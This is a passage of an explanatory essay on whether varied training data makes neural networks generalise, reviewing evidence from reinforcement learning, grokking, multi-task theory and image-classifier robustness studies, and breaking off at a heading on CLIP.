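# Does varied training make neural networks generalise, and does this hold for reinforcement learning?

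## What does the thesis claim?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers train large neural networks on data instead of writing out rules by hand. Much of its recent practice rests on the thesis that a network trained on enough varied data, and on enough different tasks, will learn solutions that also work on cases outside its training data. The thesis has held up best for images and text. Developers of image classifiers and language models repeatedly used bigger networks and a wider range of data, and their systems got better at handling unfamiliar photographs and questions.

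Reinforcement learning has a patchier record. Here a program, called an agent, acts in some environment and learns from a numerical reward. Such agents can beat expert humans at a video game and then fail when someone changes a detail of it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier. In Pong, for instance, they froze the opponent's paddle after each of its returns. Agents tend to do worse against an altered opponent, for a slightly embarrassing reason: the computer opponent in ordinary Pong follows the ball, so its paddle gives away the ball's height, and the agents had learned to go by the paddle. Across 15 altered games, IMPALA, the sturdiest of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on ten. About 130 people, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice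 on the original games, took the same test and improved on 13 of the 15. (IMPALA had started from such high scores that its average over a wider set of altered games still stayed above expert human level.)

The frozen-paddle result in Pong doesn't settle whether the thesis holds for reinforcement learning, because each agent had trained on 200 million frames of one fixed version of one game. Nothing in that training separated the ball's movement from the paddle's. The result is therefore consistent with two explanations. Reinforcement learning may generalise as well as other methods when its training is varied, or learning from reward may make it hard to benefit from variety at all.

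### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. The network takes an example and produces an output, and a second formula, the loss, measures how wrong that output is. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight to make the loss a little smaller. An optimiser moves every weight a small step that way and goes on to the next batch of examples, often for many thousands of steps. Nobody picks the rule the network ends up computing. Many rules usually fit the training examples equally well, and only some of them would work on new examples.

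In supervised learning, every example comes with its right answer, such as a photograph with the label "cat". Next-token prediction is a version of this that needs no human labelling. A program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. Language models are trained this way during pre-training, their first and longest training stage.

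Reinforcement learning has no answer sheet. The policy, here a network, chooses the agent's next action from what the agent has observed. The environment is the set of rules it acts under: which actions exist, what the agent observes, how the world responds and what feedback comes back. One run from start to finish is an episode, such as one match of Pong, and the reward might be +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise the average total reward,

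R(θ) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ],

where s is the situation at each step, a the action that the policy picks there, r the reward for it, and E the average over starting situations and chance. A language model can serve as the policy too. Its actions are then the words it writes or the commands it issues, and a program that checks the final answer can supply the reward.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts next-token prediction, which trains a model on a fixed dataset from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own outputs. A reinforcement learning agent that never opens a door therefore collects no data about what is behind it, however varied the building is.

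### The generalisation gap

To find out whether a network has learned something general, researchers hold back some cases from training and test it on those. The generalisation gap is performance on the training cases minus performance on the held-out ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same definition to agents. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no further training on the test cases. The survey's standard example is Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels are each generated from a number called the seed. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and then plays levels from the generator's whole range. The gap is its average reward on the 200 training levels minus its average reward on the full range.

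The gap between training and held-out performance can mislead. A policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly on both, so its gap is about zero. If one agent scores 90 in training and 60 on held-out levels, and another scores 40 on both, the second has the smaller gap but plays worse. A test set that is easier than the training set also shrinks the gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at held-out performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

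For a long time, most work in reinforcement learning did not measure either. Researchers trained an agent on an Atari game and reported its score on the same game, which makes the gap zero by construction. Rohin Shah (2021) explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that labelling one more image takes a few seconds, whereas building one more environment takes a very long time, so few people had enough environments to split into a training set and a test set. The shortage also meant that few agents had trained on much variety, so there was little evidence for or against the thesis.

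### Three statements of the thesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, makes the broadest of the well-known statements of the thesis. It argues that neural networks learn memorised fragments and superficial cues first because these are the quickest to learn, and that a small network trained on a narrow dataset learns nothing more because its training doesn't require it. When the problems are hard and rich enough, these shortcuts no longer work, and training forces the network into what Gwern calls "true learning". On this account, the network, the data and the computing power have to grow together, and a shortage of any one leaves the network relying on shortcuts. The essay includes reinforcement learning in its claim, citing Procgen and its predecessor CoinRun, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learn those levels individually,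 while agents trained on thousands begin to cope with new ones.

Gwern had doubts about part of this. He found the argument that predicting text must eventually require understanding logically sound but unconvincing until GPT-3 made it look practical. In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he says the hypothesis holds up. In the original essay he also wondered whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build huge multimodal networks as the backbone of reinforcement learning agents that work on thousands of tasks at once. In a note from October 2025, he says this is roughly what happened. In both cases he is assessing his own forecast, and the second forecast was about what companies would build, not whether the resulting agents would generalise.

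In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), the robotics researcher Eric Jang states the thesis as an engineering rule that large amounts of diverse data matter more for generalisation than clever assumptions built into the model. If so, generalisation depends on how fast one can feed diverse data into a network large enough to absorb it. Supervised learning does this well, and Jang calls networks trained that way "data sponges". Reinforcement learning does it badly, in his view, mainly because its gradients are so noisy that each step of improvement takes an enormous number of episodes. He still accepts the thesis for learning behaviour, but advises avoiding reinforcement learning algorithms where possible. Instead, one collects the behaviour of many policies, good and bad, trains a network by supervised learning to predict what each would do, and then asks it for the behaviour of a good one.

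Someone who firmly believes in varied data can still doubt that reinforcement learning is the way to use it. Gwern's essay expresses little of this doubt. It quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who said that when a system with memory trains by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, learning to learn simply happens and you can't stop it.

Shah's statement is the narrowest and the easiest to test. Under the slogan "Diversity is all you need", he claims that a model will be robust to changes in a feature if and only if that feature varied in training. His example is an agent that has to go to a coloured pyramid. If the pyramid is yellow in every training episode, the network can learn to "go to the yellow thing", which earns full reward, and there is no pressure to learn anything more general. If the pyramids are yellow, blue, green, red, orange and black, learning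 a separate trick for each colour becomes awkward, and a general computation that takes the colour as an input works better. An agent that learns this computation should also be able to go to a purple pyramid.

Shah adds that this is not literally true and describes only a first-order main effect, the largest influence among several. The "if and only if" can fail in both directions. With only six colours, a large network may learn a separate habit for each, and the agent then still fails on the purple pyramid even though colour varied in training. Or the network may recognise pyramids by their shape from the start, so that a new colour does no harm even though colour never varied. The rule also doesn't specify how much variation is enough, or whether varying colour helps with anything except colour.

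Shah differs from Gwern on that last point. According to Gwern, enough training on enough different problems produces abilities that don't correspond to anything varied on purpose, such as learning a new task from a few examples. Shah was commenting on XLand, a three-dimensional world in which DeepMind generated both the maps and the goals, and he expected its agents to fail in any environment that did not look very much like XLand. One can accept everything he wrote about pyramids and still think that training on more coloured pyramids would never produce a general agent.

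### How strong a claim?

The claim that varied training "makes networks generalise" may mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for the weakest version to support the strongest.

The mildest version of the thesis is that an agent trained on varied levels will also do well on new levels from the same generator. For example, *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions by searching a fictional universe, then tested them in a newly generated universe of the same size. The models did as well there as in the training universe, at every level of question difficulty, and slightly worse in a universe ten times larger. This is good evidence that they learned to search and had not merely memorised facts. The paper calls the new universes "unseen environments", but the search task and the way the models act stay the same while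 the facts change. The test therefore shows generalisation to new instances of the same task, with a modest extension to larger ones.

A stronger version of the thesis covers new values of a feature that varied in training, such as the colour of Shah's purple pyramid. How strong it is depends on where the new value lies. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three cases, which can be illustrated with pyramids that vary in size as well as colour. An agent that has seen pyramids from 10 to 50 centimetres tall interpolates when it meets one of 33 centimetres. If it has seen small and large red pyramids but only small blue ones, it has to combine familiar values in a new way when it meets a large blue one. A pyramid two metres tall is outside the training range, so the agent has to extrapolate. Kirk and colleagues also point out that when two features always move together in training, the policy cannot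 learn that they can vary separately, and every kind of generalisation becomes harder. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle moved together in roughly this way.

The strongest version of the thesis is that an agent with enough varied experience will cope with new tasks or new rules. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent succeeded 66.7% of the time in ALFWorld settings it had not seen, but only 5.7% of the time on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with different commands and goals. Training the model to also predict how the environment would respond to its actions raised these rates to 76.3% and 10.8%. The low WebShop scores do not refute the thesis, because the agent trained in a single environment and the thesis predicts transfer only after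 wide variety. They do show that success on new instances of a familiar task is poor evidence that an agent will cope with new rules.

### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

Like the claim itself, "more variety" comes in several strengths. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use "environment scaling" for quite different activities, and they sort these by what a project adds to training. Pong can illustrate all of these activities.

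Trajectory scaling means training an agent on more trajectories. A trajectory is a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what feedback it got in one run. For example, ten million more matches of ordinary Pong give the agent more practice at the same game.

Task scaling adds things to achieve without changing the rules. Formally, a task consists of a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success. One could keep the same ball, paddles and controls but ask the agent to win without conceding more than five points, to keep a rally going for a minute, or to recover from 15–20 down.

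Environment scaling means training an agent under more sets of rules. Zhang and colleagues define an environment by its possible states, the available actions, how the world responds to them, what the agent can observe and what feedback it receives. A new version of Pong might change the actions by letting the paddle move sideways, the world's response by putting gravity on the ball, the observations by hiding the middle of the court, or the feedback by announcing the score only at the end of the match. Two versions count as the same environment over a given number of steps if no way of playing would reveal a difference between them within those steps, even if they share no code.

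By this standard, the frozen opponent in Pong is a new environment because the world responds differently, even though most human players would call it the same game on an easy setting. A Procgen level with a new map but the same physics is a new starting condition, so training on ten thousand maps counts as task scaling. Zhang and colleagues give a measure of how differently two environments behave but set no threshold for a "meaningful" difference. Two projects that each advertise a thousand environments may therefore offer very different amounts of variety.

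The position paper argues that only environment scaling trains agents to adapt to changed rules. Task scaling maximises average performance over many tasks in one environment, while environment scaling maximises average performance over many environments. A policy can be excellent by the first measure and poor by the second, so pursuing the first will not in general achieve the second. This formal argument is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that the two aims differ. An agent could do well in a thousand training environments and still fail in the next one. Only an experiment can settle whether it does, and the paper doesn't run one. The paper also concedes that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under one stable set of rules.

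### What would count as transfer to reinforcement learning

For the thesis to hold in reinforcement learning, performance on held-out cases has to rise as training variety rises, and the test has to match the strength of the claim. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) uses a pool of 200 environments for models that handle images and text, and keeps 30 of them out of training. It then tests each model on fresh instances of the environments it had trained in and, separately, on the 30. A gain in the first test supports the mild claim. Only a gain in the second is evidence about new environments, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the 30 resemble the other 170, since all of them come from the same pool.

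A fair comparison changes only how varied the training is and holds the number of episodes or the amount of computation fixed. Otherwise, an agent that trains in a hundred environments for ten times as long as one that trains in ten may do better because of the extra training.

Experiments on language models need one more control, because the models are already pre-trained. A good score in a new environment may reflect what the model could already do, so the experiment should measure the change from before reinforcement learning to after it. Hu et al. (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, made that comparison for a range of openly available models and also trained their own models on single domains. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks, but on domains that call for a different pattern of reasoning the gains were inconsistent and could vanish. This is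 evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generalises by itself. It is weaker evidence about the thesis, because training on a single domain is another case of training without much variety.

A curve of held-out performance against the number of training environments would test the thesis better than any single comparison. In *Proposal*, published soon after XLand, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested measuring how an agent's generalisation changes with the complexity of the problem, as researchers had already charted language models' error against their size and data. They saw variable complexity as a key difference between reinforcement learning and language modelling. If the curve climbs steadily, the thesis carries over to reinforcement learning. A flat curve could have two causes. If the agent does well in its training environments and badly elsewhere, it learned something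 narrow despite the variety, which would be a real failure of the thesis. If it does badly in training as well, the algorithm never learned from the variety, and Jang's complaint is the likelier explanation.

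## Why would varied demands make a network generalise instead of memorise?

A network can generalise even when it has enough room to memorise its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They gave the images random labels, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck" and nothing in the picture helped to predict the label. A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned every training label, but it scored 9.78% on new images, which is about what guessing gives. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again got 100% of the training images right, and it also got 85.75% of the new ones right.

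The network that learned from true labels could therefore have memorised them all, and its size doesn't explain why it also learned something useful. Another possible explanation is regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage memorising. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Using both raised accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the generalisation was there without them.

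Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted all the labels, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. They learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions, so a network can generalise and memorise at the same time.

The network's design also mattered a great deal. A plainer network of similar size, without the built-in structure for handling images, also fitted the true training labels perfectly but got only 52.39% of new images right. Both networks were trained on the same data, so the data alone didn't determine which solution training found.

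### The price of a lookup table

The usual argument is that varied demands favour generalising because a memorising network has to store more with each new demand, while a general rule stays the same length however many cases it covers.

Addition modulo 97 lets us compare the storage needed for memorising sums with that needed for learning the rule. To add modulo 97, you add two numbers from 0 to 96 and subtract 97 if the total is 97 or more, so 50 + 60 = 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, and each answer takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, to store. A lookup table for 30% of the sums takes about 18,600 bits, and one for all of them takes about 62,100. The rule for adding is the same however many sums the network must answer. If the numbers appear as meaningless symbols, the network must also store which symbol stands for which number, but that takes only 97 × 6.6 = 640 bits. A lookup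 table therefore takes less storage than the rule for 50 training sums (330 bits), but far more for a few thousand.

The calculation shows that a solution needing less storage than memorisation exists, but not that training will find it, or that anything would push a network with ample spare capacity towards it. A network of 400,000 weights could hold the entire addition table even if each weight stored only a sixth of a bit.

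### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) ran almost exactly this test. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 400,000 weights. They trained it on part of the table for an arithmetic operation, then had it fill in the rest. Every number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 12 comes after 11.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps, but its answers on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000. By about a million steps, it was answering nearly all the unseen questions correctly. Power and colleagues named this late jump "grokking".

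Much of the evidence fits the argument that memorising varied examples takes more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, cut the training data needed to generalise by more than half compared with most other changes to the method. The output weights of a network that had learned modular addition formed a circular pattern when plotted, like the hours on a clock. Memorising the answers would not require this arrangement. Reducing the amount of data also delayed generalisation. When networks trained on 25–30% of a table of ways to reorder five objects, each percentage point removed increased the median training time before generalisation by 40–50%.

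Other results fit the small-weights explanation less well. The million-step run generalised without weight decay, so an explicit penalty on large weights isn't necessary. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values worked almost as well as pulling them towards zero, which suggests that a preference for small weights is only part of the explanation.

The failures are harder to fit to this explanation. The transformer never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within its training budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from. That rule can be written in a dozen characters, while storing 95% of the table takes about 59,000 bits, but the network still memorised those entries. Yet it did learn an odd-looking rule that required dividing if the second number was odd and subtracting if it was even, so a rule that is short in algebra is evidently not always short for a transformer.

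Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his rule about diversity doesn't easily explain grokking. The training data are the same before and after the network starts to generalise, so varied data can't be all that matters. He guessed that memorising solutions are complicated and never give fully confident predictions, so training keeps changing the network until it happens to reach the general solution, where it stays. But he noted that this guess implies larger networks should be more likely to memorise, and he expected the opposite.

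Researchers have since found that grokking depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data well and still do badly on new data. They do best on new data when their weights are neither too large nor too small. Using this explanation, the researchers produced grokking on images and text and removed it from arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in other statistical methods, including linear regression, and suggested it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. The long delay is therefore not a general feature of learning. Even in the original experiments, accuracy on unseen questions lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones when the training set was larger.

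### Why should the simpler function be right?

This argument assumes that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, and that simple functions are the ones that work on new cases.

The first has some support. Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, reaches the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the training data perfectly. Several research groups have proposed that deep networks have a similar built-in bias towards smooth functions or functions with short descriptions.

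The second assumption has less support. Classical learning theory does have a theorem linking simplicity to generalisation, but as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, it relies on limiting the family of functions a method can choose from. If the family is limited, a function that does well in training will probably also do well on new data from the same source, however complicated that function is. Networks that can fit random labels are not choosing from a limited family, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the newer explanations, training picks a simple function from an enormous family, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to generalisation.

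They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. The curve y = sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, yet it is so flexible that the classical theory offers no guarantee that it will generalise. Similarly, the cubic formula that the transformer never learned is simple only to someone who already has multiplication and powers to build with.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does well on every possible problem. The addition table shows why. If one cell is hidden, any of 97 numbers could fill it without contradicting the visible cells. If all 97 were equally likely, any guess would have a 1 in 97 chance of being right, whether the network had learned the rule or memorised the visible cells. A method can do better only if it favours some answers and those answers happen to be right.

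This doesn't refute the thesis, because the problems people care about are not a random sample of all possible tables. But it does limit what varied data can achieve alone. Training data can rule out functions that don't fit them, but can't separate two functions that give the same outputs on every training case. If the simpler of the two is wrong, as when an image classifier relies on a misleading background, ruling it out requires training cases where it fails.

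Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why a preference for simplicity works as often as it does, but endorse neither. The first is that the world itself is simple, which they think requires a strong assumption and explains little. The second is that people collect, sort and standardise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. If the second is even partly right, success on carefully prepared data is weaker evidence that a network will succeed on data nobody has prepared.

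### What many related tasks add

So far the demands have all been examples of a single task. The thesis also claims that different tasks help one another. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) works out when this should happen. In its example of handwritten characters, recognising "A" and recognising "B" are separate tasks, but both become easier once a network has learned to undo small rotations and changes of size. Such shared intermediate computations are called features. A network that learns many of these tasks together can use the examples from all of them to find good features.

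Baxter proved that, up to constant factors, the number of examples sufficient for each task is

a + b/n,

where n is the number of tasks learned together, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complex the range of possible features is. Take a = 100 and b = 100,000, and ignore the constant factors. A network that learns one task needs 100 + 100,000 = 100,100 examples. If it learns 1,000 related tasks, it needs 100 + 100 = 200 examples of each. The total rises only from 100,100 to 200,000, although the network now does a thousand times as many things.

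This saving applies to the training tasks, and a network can achieve it with too few tasks for the theory to guarantee that the features will work on new ones. Baxter's guarantee for new tasks requires a number of training tasks that grows in proportion to b, which in the example means something like 100,000 tasks rather than 1,000. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum.

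Baxter's result assumes that the tasks share features and that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. He calls this source an "environment", which has a different meaning in reinforcement learning. If the tasks share no useful features, learning them together doesn't help. In an experiment he cites, a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for learning 2,600 others. The bound doesn't imply that the same measure would help with recognising speech.

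### Fewer solutions to more tasks

Varied demands may also help because fewer networks can meet them all. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins called this idea the contravariance principle. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) later applied it to representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside a network, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for five, so training on more tasks should push different networks towards the same solution. They expect that solution to reflect the world that produced the data, and therefore to generalise better.

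Adding tasks can never enlarge the set of adequate networks, because any network that does all ten tasks well also does the first five well. But that set still includes an enormous lookup table covering the training cases of all ten tasks. To explain generalisation, the argument therefore also needs a bias towards simple solutions, as Huh and colleagues say. They suggest that this bias gets stronger as networks grow.

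Huh and colleagues' evidence is a correlation. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks in a standard set also represented images more similarly to one another. Language models and image models became more alike as the language models improved, but the similarity reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

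Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of the principle into theorems. A network computes in layers, each made up of many units. Suppose a simple linear conversion turns the activity of one network into that of another at two neighbouring layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove that many individual units must then match as well, up to scale. The matching share in the earlier layer is at least

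m / d,

where d is the number of units in that layer of the first network and m is the smallest number the task forces the layer to use. The number m serves as their measure of difficulty. If a layer has 100 units and the task cannot be done with fewer than 80, at least 80% of the units have a counterpart in the other network. An easy task that needs only five guarantees a match for 5%.

They also prove that, for two sufficiently small networks solving a sufficiently hard task, if the last layers match, the earlier layers do too. The networks in the random-label experiment were far larger than their task required, so we can infer little about them from results about minimal networks. The theorems are also about how similar two solutions are, and two networks can agree perfectly while both being wrong about a new case.

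The choice of tasks may matter more than the number. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2024, concludes that representations converge on the structure behind the data if the tasks together span it. For example, a thousand tasks that depend only on an object's colour would not force a network to represent its shape.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests in a controlled setting whether models converge on similar internal maps. The training data come from seven geometric tasks about the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Models trained on a single task developed differently shaped maps, while models trained on several tasks developed similar ones, even when they had no tasks in common.

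### How many tasks does it take?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest direct test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on linear regression, a problem simple enough that the best possible answer can be calculated.

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. In each example, the transformer receives a list of eight inputs, x, and an output, y. To get y, each input is multiplied by the matching number in w, and the results are added up with a little random noise. After up to 16 examples with the same w, the transformer has to predict the next output. A transformer that does this for a new w is learning in context, which means it infers the task from the examples without any change to its weights.

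Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different w's in training but kept the total amount of training fixed at 128 million sequences of examples, so more tasks meant less practice on each, and extra training can't account for the results. They compared the transformer with two methods. The first, a memoriser, stores all the training w's and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, is a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples. It is the best possible strategy when w may be any list from the random source.

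With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, excellent on the tasks it had trained on and poor on new ones. Above 64, it began to do better than the memoriser on new tasks, and by about 32,000 its performance on them was close to that of ridge regression.

The improvement on new tasks was gradual, but the effect of giving the transformer more practice on the same set of tasks changed more sharply. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra practice made it more like the memoriser, and so worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, extra practice made it more like ridge regression, although the memoriser would still have scored better on the training tasks.

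The transformer may have learned a general procedure for regression because that takes less storage than memorising. Memorising 32,768 tasks means storing 262,144 numbers, while a regression procedure stays the same size however many tasks there are. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had simply run out of room and stored the tasks in a blurred form, which would also help with new ones. They built a blurred memoriser and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

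The threshold depended on the set-up. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. This would be expected if extra capacity makes memorising easier, but it is hard to reconcile with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that larger networks favour simple solutions more strongly. However, widening the larger transformer made no difference, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

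Harder tasks needed surprisingly little extra variety. With 8, 16 and 32 numbers in w, the threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. It only doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the transformer evidently didn't need examples from every part of that space.

The new tasks were also linear regressions drawn at random from the same distribution, as Baxter's theory requires. The experiment shows that training on enough tasks of one kind can enable a network to do new tasks of that kind. It doesn't give a threshold for language, where, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to count the tasks.

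### Good outputs from a disordered network

A network that passes every test may still not have learned one general rule. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that produce exactly the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so researchers can display each unit's contribution as an image. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The other learned to copy the finished picture by gradient descent.

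Internally, the bred networks tended to handle a regularity such as symmetry once and reuse it. The trained networks were fractured, meaning they split one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, meaning they tied unrelated features together. In an entangled image generator, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues compare such networks to badly written software, with the same calculation copied into many places. A fractured language model might have one mechanism for arithmetic in physics problems and another for arithmetic in calculus. It could do well on both and still fail in an area with little training data, because neither mechanism carries over.

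This is a good reason not to infer a general rule from good scores. It is weaker as an objection to the thesis, because each trained network had a single fixed picture to reproduce, and the argument for the thesis predicts generality only when demands grow. Kumar and colleagues expect the disorder mostly where training pursues one fixed objective, and they only hypothesise that it occurs in large models. The circular pattern in the modular addition networks shows that gradient descent can produce an orderly representation, at least when the task has a compact rule.

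In the experiment with cities, some tasks made generalisation worse even after models had been trained on all seven. The researchers added new cities to these models by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of data. The harmful tasks, which *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* calls "divergent", kept the new cities from fitting into the models' existing maps.

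## What has computer vision shown?

Much of the early support for the idea that varied training makes networks generalise came from computer vision. The usual test is classification, in which a network picks a label for a photograph from a fixed list. For years the standard dataset was ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and rocking chair, and 50,000 more for testing. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet in 2012, helped to start the current era of deep learning. Over the next five years networks became much larger and computers much more powerful, but the largest training set in common use stayed at about a million images.

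### Three hundred million images

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tried a much larger one. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images. An algorithm had sorted the images into 18,291 categories and got about a fifth of the labels wrong, sometimes confusing tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Sun and colleagues trained networks on the whole collection and on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They then trained each network further on object detection, which means finding and naming the objects in a picture. The detection score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

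score ≈ a + b × log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of images and a and b are constants for the task. Going from 10 to 100 million images adds b points, and the next b points take a billion images. On a standard detection test, a network that started from JFT-300M scored 36.7, against 34.3 for one that started from ImageNet.

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) lists a second group whose results also improved logarithmically with the amount of data. Google later built a collection of nearly 3 billion images, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that training on it produced a better model than training on JFT-300M, with no increase in model size. The advantage appeared before the model had gone through JFT-300M once, so repeated images can't fully explain it.

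One of Sun and colleagues' results does not fit well with the idea that placing more demands on a network helps it generalise. They trained two networks on 30 million images each, one with about a thousand categories and the other with all 18,000. The first scored 31.2 on detection and the second 31.9, so having eighteen times as many categories made almost no difference. However, sorting pictures into 18,000 categories is arguably still only one kind of task.

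### A test set built twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set to find out how much scores depend on the particular images in it. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from around the same time, and gave the same labelling instructions to workers on the same crowdsourcing platform. Networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. The network that did best on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

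The ranking of the networks hardly changed on the new images, and better networks lost slightly less. This suggests that the drop did not come from years of competition tuning the networks to the old test images, since the newest networks had benefited most from any such tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder, and they could get almost the original scores back by using only the easiest ones. A small difference in how people chose the images apparently lowered a network's score by ten points.

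The losses were also very regular. A network's accuracy on the new images was close to

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this regularity to separate robustness from general skill. They define effective robustness as a network's accuracy on the changed test minus the accuracy that its original score predicts. Take a network that scores 80% on the old test. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one, so if it actually gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A network that scores 85% and 74.2% is better on both tests, but its effective robustness is about zero because the line already predicts 74.2%. (Taori and colleagues fitted a slightly curved line, which makes little difference here.)

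They compared 204 networks on several sets of naturally occurring images. Most techniques designed to make networks robust didn't help. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that was unreliable. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram photographs were 1.5 points above it. But a network of the same type that Sun and colleagues had used, also trained on JFT-300M, was 0.2 points below it.

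Changes of style produced larger differences. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet categories as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. On this dataset, networks with extra training data reached an effective robustness as high as 29.1 points, though again unevenly. Altering the training images also helped. Distorting them in many artificial ways gave 11.2 points, and altering them specifically to mislead the network gave 22.7.

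Taori and colleagues also trained networks on parts of ImageNet, some as small as a thirty-second of the images or an eighth of the categories. The smaller sets lowered accuracy, but the networks stayed on the same line. So, at least up to ImageNet's size, more photographs from the same source made networks more accurate without making them more robust.

### Lions and grass

Shortcut learning would explain why adding more data of the same kind doesn't help. A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the training data but isn't what the label refers to. For example, if nearly every training photograph of a lion shows dry grassland, a network can label them correctly by detecting the grass. The shortcut would work just as well with ten times as many of these photographs, but adding a few thousand of lions in zoos and of grassland without lions would make it fail during training. *Generalization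 in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) includes a picture of a lion on a city block that any person would recognise but some popular networks get wrong.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of one problem, which they call shortcut learning. The Atari agents that followed the opponent's paddle had also learned a shortcut.

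### CLIP

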